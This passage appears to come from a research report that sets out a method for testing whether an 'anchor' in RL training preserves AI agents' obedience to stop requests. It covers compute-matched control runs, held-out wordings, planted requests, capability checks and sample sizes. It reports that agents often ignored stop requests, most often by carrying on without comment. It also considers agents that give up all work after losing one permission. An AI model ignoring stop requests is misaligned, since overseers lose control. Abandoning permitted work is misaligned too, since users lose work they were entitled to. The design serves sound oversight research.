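To find out whether an anchor preserves obedience to stop requests, a developer could start three runs from the same model:

1. Reinforcement learning on the tasks, with no anchor.
2. The same task training with the anchor added.
3. Task training with no anchor, continued until it has used as much computation as run 2.

The third run is necessary because an anchor can add a lot of computation. InstructGPT's pretraining loss doubled the training time, so a comparison that matched only the number of task updates would not show what the same computation could have achieved without an anchor. Each run needs several random seeds, and the developer should also test the starting model to tell whether a run preserved obedience or added it.

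No training run should include the stop requests used in the test. If the anchor covers a cap on requests, a stop request tests transfer to a new rule. If the anchor includes some stop requests, the test should use different wordings and different tasks, and report results for each separately. Stopping must also reduce the model's reward, for example because the tasks reward only finished work. Otherwise, task training may not weaken obedience, and there would be no loss of obedience for the anchor to prevent.

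The test requests should arrive early, midway and late, in the conversation and in tool output. Some should ask the agent to pause and resume later, and others should withdraw a permission but leave the rest of the task in place. Planted requests, which the agent should ignore, would test whether an anchor has merely made the agent easier to interrupt. Biyani and colleagues' method of replaying a fixed history puts every model in the same situation, but it blocks the model's commands and records only its immediate response. A full comparison would also let the agents keep running, to check whether they stop. Scoring has to count agents that carry on without comment, since explicit refusals and postponements made up only 17% of the non-compliant responses on software repair and 29% on command-line work.

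The developer should measure capability separately, on the same tasks without interruptions. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a study of web agents, pairs each interrupted run with an uninterrupted one. For pauses and withdrawn permissions, the developer should also measure how much of the permitted work the agent finishes afterwards, because an agent that gives up entirely when it loses one permission would score perfectly on compliance.

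When failures are rare, detecting a change in their rate takes many tests. A developer needs about 430 independent tests of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 10% to 5%, at the usual 5% significance level. Repeated interruptions of the same task are not independent tests, so most of the 430 should come from different tasks.
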